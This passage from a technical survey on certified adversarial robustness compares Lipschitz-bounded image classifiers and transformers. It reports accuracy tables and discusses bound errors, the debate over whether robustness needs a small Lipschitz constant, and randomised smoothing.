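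Their tests on VGG19 show how the three methods combine. The table gives test accuracy with the cap on the Euclidean operator norm.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.39% | 56.14% |
| Cap | 88.98% | 57.51% |
| Dropout | 89.55% | 53.50% |
| Dropout and cap | 89.70% | 58.19% |
| Batch normalisation | 90.45% | 64.17% |
| Batch normalisation and cap | 93.25% | 70.19% |
| All three | 93.36% | 67.74% |

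The cap helped most in networks with batch normalisation, where it raised accuracy by 3 points on CIFAR-10 and 6 on CIFAR-100. Adding dropout to the cap and batch normalisation helped slightly on CIFAR-10 but lowered accuracy by 2.5 points on CIFAR-100. In a wide residual network with batch normalisation, the cap raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 only from 78.30% to 78.98%. These results show that a cap can be combined with batch normalisation and dropout, but they measure accuracy on unaltered images, not certified accuracy, which needs a much smaller bound.

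### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

A certificate is useful only if the margin is large compared with the Lipschitz constant, so designers of 1-Lipschitz networks also train for large margins. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of length 0.07 reduced it to zero. A 1-Lipschitz classifier had a certified radius of about 0.24 for the same image.

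The next table gives CIFAR-10 results collected by Hu and colleagues. The lengths are Euclidean, with pixel values from 0 to 1. BRONet is a 2025 network with orthogonal convolutions. None of these networks were trained on extra data.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex potential layers | 236 | 78.5% | 64.4% | 33.0% |
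| SLL | 236 | 73.3% | 64.8% | 47.1% |
| LiResNet | 83 | 81.0% | 69.8% | 42.9% |
| BRONet | 68 | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, smaller | 64 | 81.5% | 71.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt, larger | 256 | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |

The larger LipNeXt is better on clean images and at the small radius but worse at the large one, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small data set. With extra images from a generative model, a LipNeXt of 512 million parameters reached 92.7% clean accuracy, 81.7% certified accuracy at radius 0.14 and 55.8% at radius 0.42. BRONet with extra images reached 87.2%, 78.3% and 54.5%. More data has diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% certified accuracy.

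These radii are small compared with the attacks in most robustness studies. An attack that changes each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8 out of 255 has a Euclidean length of 1.74, about 12 times the smaller radius. A certificate at 0.14 therefore provides little assurance against such an attack.

ImageNet is much harder. Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for radii of 0.14 and 1, and the table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy.

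| Network | Parameters | Extra images | Radius 0.14 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 45.6%, 35.0% | 18.8%, 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3%, 37.6% | not reported |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3%, 40.7% | not reported |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0%, 41.2% | 41.0%, 22.4% |

At a radius of 1, LipNeXt improved on LiResNet by 8 percentage points. At a radius of 0.14, it beat BRONet with extra images by only half a point, while using about 23 times as many parameters. Its clean accuracy of 57.0% is about 19 points below an ordinary ResNet50's.

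LipNeXt's advantage is that its computing needs stay manageable as it grows. It trains reliably with 16-bit numbers, while LiResNet sometimes overflowed and needed 32 bits, and BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers. On one machine with eight H100 processors, a pass through ImageNet took 8.9 minutes for a LipNeXt with a billion parameters and 10.5 minutes for BRONet. On 400 ImageNet classes, making LipNeXt four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Making it deeper helped only up to 64 layers.

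### When the bound itself is wrong

A certificate holds only if the computed bound is at least as large as the true constant. The power method approaches the operator norm from below, so stopping it early gives a bound that is too small. For example, if a convex potential layer has one unit with W = 1 but ‖W‖ is estimated as 0.9, the layer computes x − 2.47·ReLU(x), and its constant is 1.47 instead of 1. Twenty such layers could have a constant of about 2,000 but be certified as having a constant of 1. Brau and colleagues recommend methods such as Gram iteration, which approach the norm from above.

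Rounding and programming errors can also invalidate a certificate. Brau and colleagues describe an audit by Tobler and colleagues of GloRo, a program that trains and certifies Lipschitz-bounded networks. In one demonstration, GloRo certified 98.42% of MNIST test images against perturbations of length 1.58, yet an attack found adversarial examples within that length for a larger share of images. Low-precision training, one of LipNeXt's strengths, also makes the guarantee depend on accurate arithmetic throughout.

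### Transformers

Standard attention layers have no finite global Lipschitz constant, so a transformer needs more rebuilding than a convolutional network. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) replaced each skip connection with the weighted average, using a = (N − 1)/N for N layers. They scaled down the attention scores, removed layer normalisation and capped the norm of every weight matrix after each training step. To make the caps easier to enforce, they used Muon, an optimiser whose updates have a known maximum norm.

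They tested the design on a language model with 145 million parameters. Accuracy is the share of next tokens (words or parts of words) that the model predicts correctly. The bounds use the largest root-mean-square norm of any token in the text, so they aren't comparable with the Euclidean bounds for image classifiers.

| Model | Cap on each weight matrix | Training tokens (billions) | Lipschitz upper bound | Accuracy |
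|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | None | 0.7 | None | 39.4% |
| Rebuilt transformer | 1 | 0.7 | 10 | 21.2% |
| Rebuilt transformer | 8 | 0.7 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| Rebuilt transformer | 16 | 2.8 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |
| Rebuilt transformer | None | 0.7 | None | Training diverged |

Matching the ordinary transformer required a bound of 10²⁶⁴ and four times as much training text. The weighted average is 1-Lipschitz only if the block inside it is, and the block no longer is when the caps are above 1. If a block has Lipschitz constant K, each layer multiplies the bound by a + (1 − a)·K, where a is the weight on the skip connection. For attention, K also depends on how large the signals can become.

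The bound of 10²⁶⁴ is probably very loose. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in that model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary transformer. But small activations do not imply that the outputs change little when the input changes, and Newhouse and colleagues did not measure that sensitivity for the large model.

Small models did better. A transformer with a Lipschitz bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy at predicting Shakespeare's text one character at a time. Newhouse and colleagues also compared two small image classifiers that both had 45% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. The one with a bound of 15.2 lost accuracy more slowly under attack than the one with a bound of 7,618.8. The two also used different optimisers, so their different weight limits may not explain the whole difference. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has yet certified a transformer at radii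 comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Does robustness need a small constant?

Liang and Huang prove in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* (2021) that large layer norms need not give a network a large global Lipschitz constant, and that a large global constant need not make the network steep near the data. The usual argument for limiting the weights assumes both, and adds that a network that is steep near the data is easy to fool.

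Large weight norms do not always give a large global Lipschitz constant. For example, ReLU(−1000·ReLU(1000x)) is zero for every x, so its constant is 0, although each weight has size 1,000. A network with a large global constant is also not always steep near the data. If one class sits at x = 0 and the other at x = 1, a network can output −1 up to x = 0.49, rise to +1 by x = 0.51 and stay there. Its constant is 100, but no perturbation below 0.5 changes the predicted class at either data point. Narrowing the rise can make the constant arbitrarily large. Liang and Huang prove that such networks exist whenever the classes are far enough apart for the size of the attack.

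Their experiments support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence. They trained four image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with several methods that shrink the layer norms, then attacked them with AutoAttack, changing each pixel by up to 1/255. The strongest setting of each method usually lowered accuracy under attack. For a ResNet-18, strong weight decay lowered it from 37.0% to 28.2%, while a moderate cap of 1.5 on the singular values raised it to 43.2%. With pixel changes of up to 4/255, accuracy was close to zero for all these networks.

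They also found that adversarially trained networks had layer norms at least as large as those of ordinary networks. But their formulas for the norms cover the convolutions without batch normalisation's multipliers, and in a ResNet, batch normalisation makes the scale of the raw convolution weights almost irrelevant to the function the network computes. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the effective weights were large.

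Liang and Huang also argue that a Lipschitz limit reduces what a network can express. For example, no 1-Lipschitz function can match 1/x between 0.5 and 1, because the slope there reaches 4 in magnitude. This matters when the output has to match a particular number, but dividing all of a classifier's scores by the same positive constant doesn't change its predictions. The harder problem for a classifier is getting a large margin relative to its Lipschitz constant, and the figures above show how much accuracy is lost in doing so.

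Brau and colleagues reply that robustness and certifiability are separate properties. A network can be hard to fool without anyone being able to prove it, and a linear classifier is easy to certify even if tiny perturbations fool it. In the one-dimensional example, the steep network has a score of size 1 at each data point and a constant of 100, so the Lipschitz certificate guarantees a radius of only 0.01. A network that computes 2x − 1 classifies every input the same way as the steep one and is therefore equally robust, but its constant is 2, so its certificate guarantees the full 0.5.

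Some certificates don't require a small global Lipschitz constant. Verification programs can check the region around one input, but an exact check is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Randomised smoothing adds noise to many copies of the input and takes a majority vote of the network's predictions. The vote probabilities, after a fixed transformation, have a Lipschitz constant that depends only on the amount of noise, so the underlying network can keep its ordinary batch normalisation and skip connections. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the two leading classes get 90% and 10% of the votes, the certified radius is 0.64. The guarantee holds only with high probability because it relies on a sample of votes. Each prediction also requires running the network many times.
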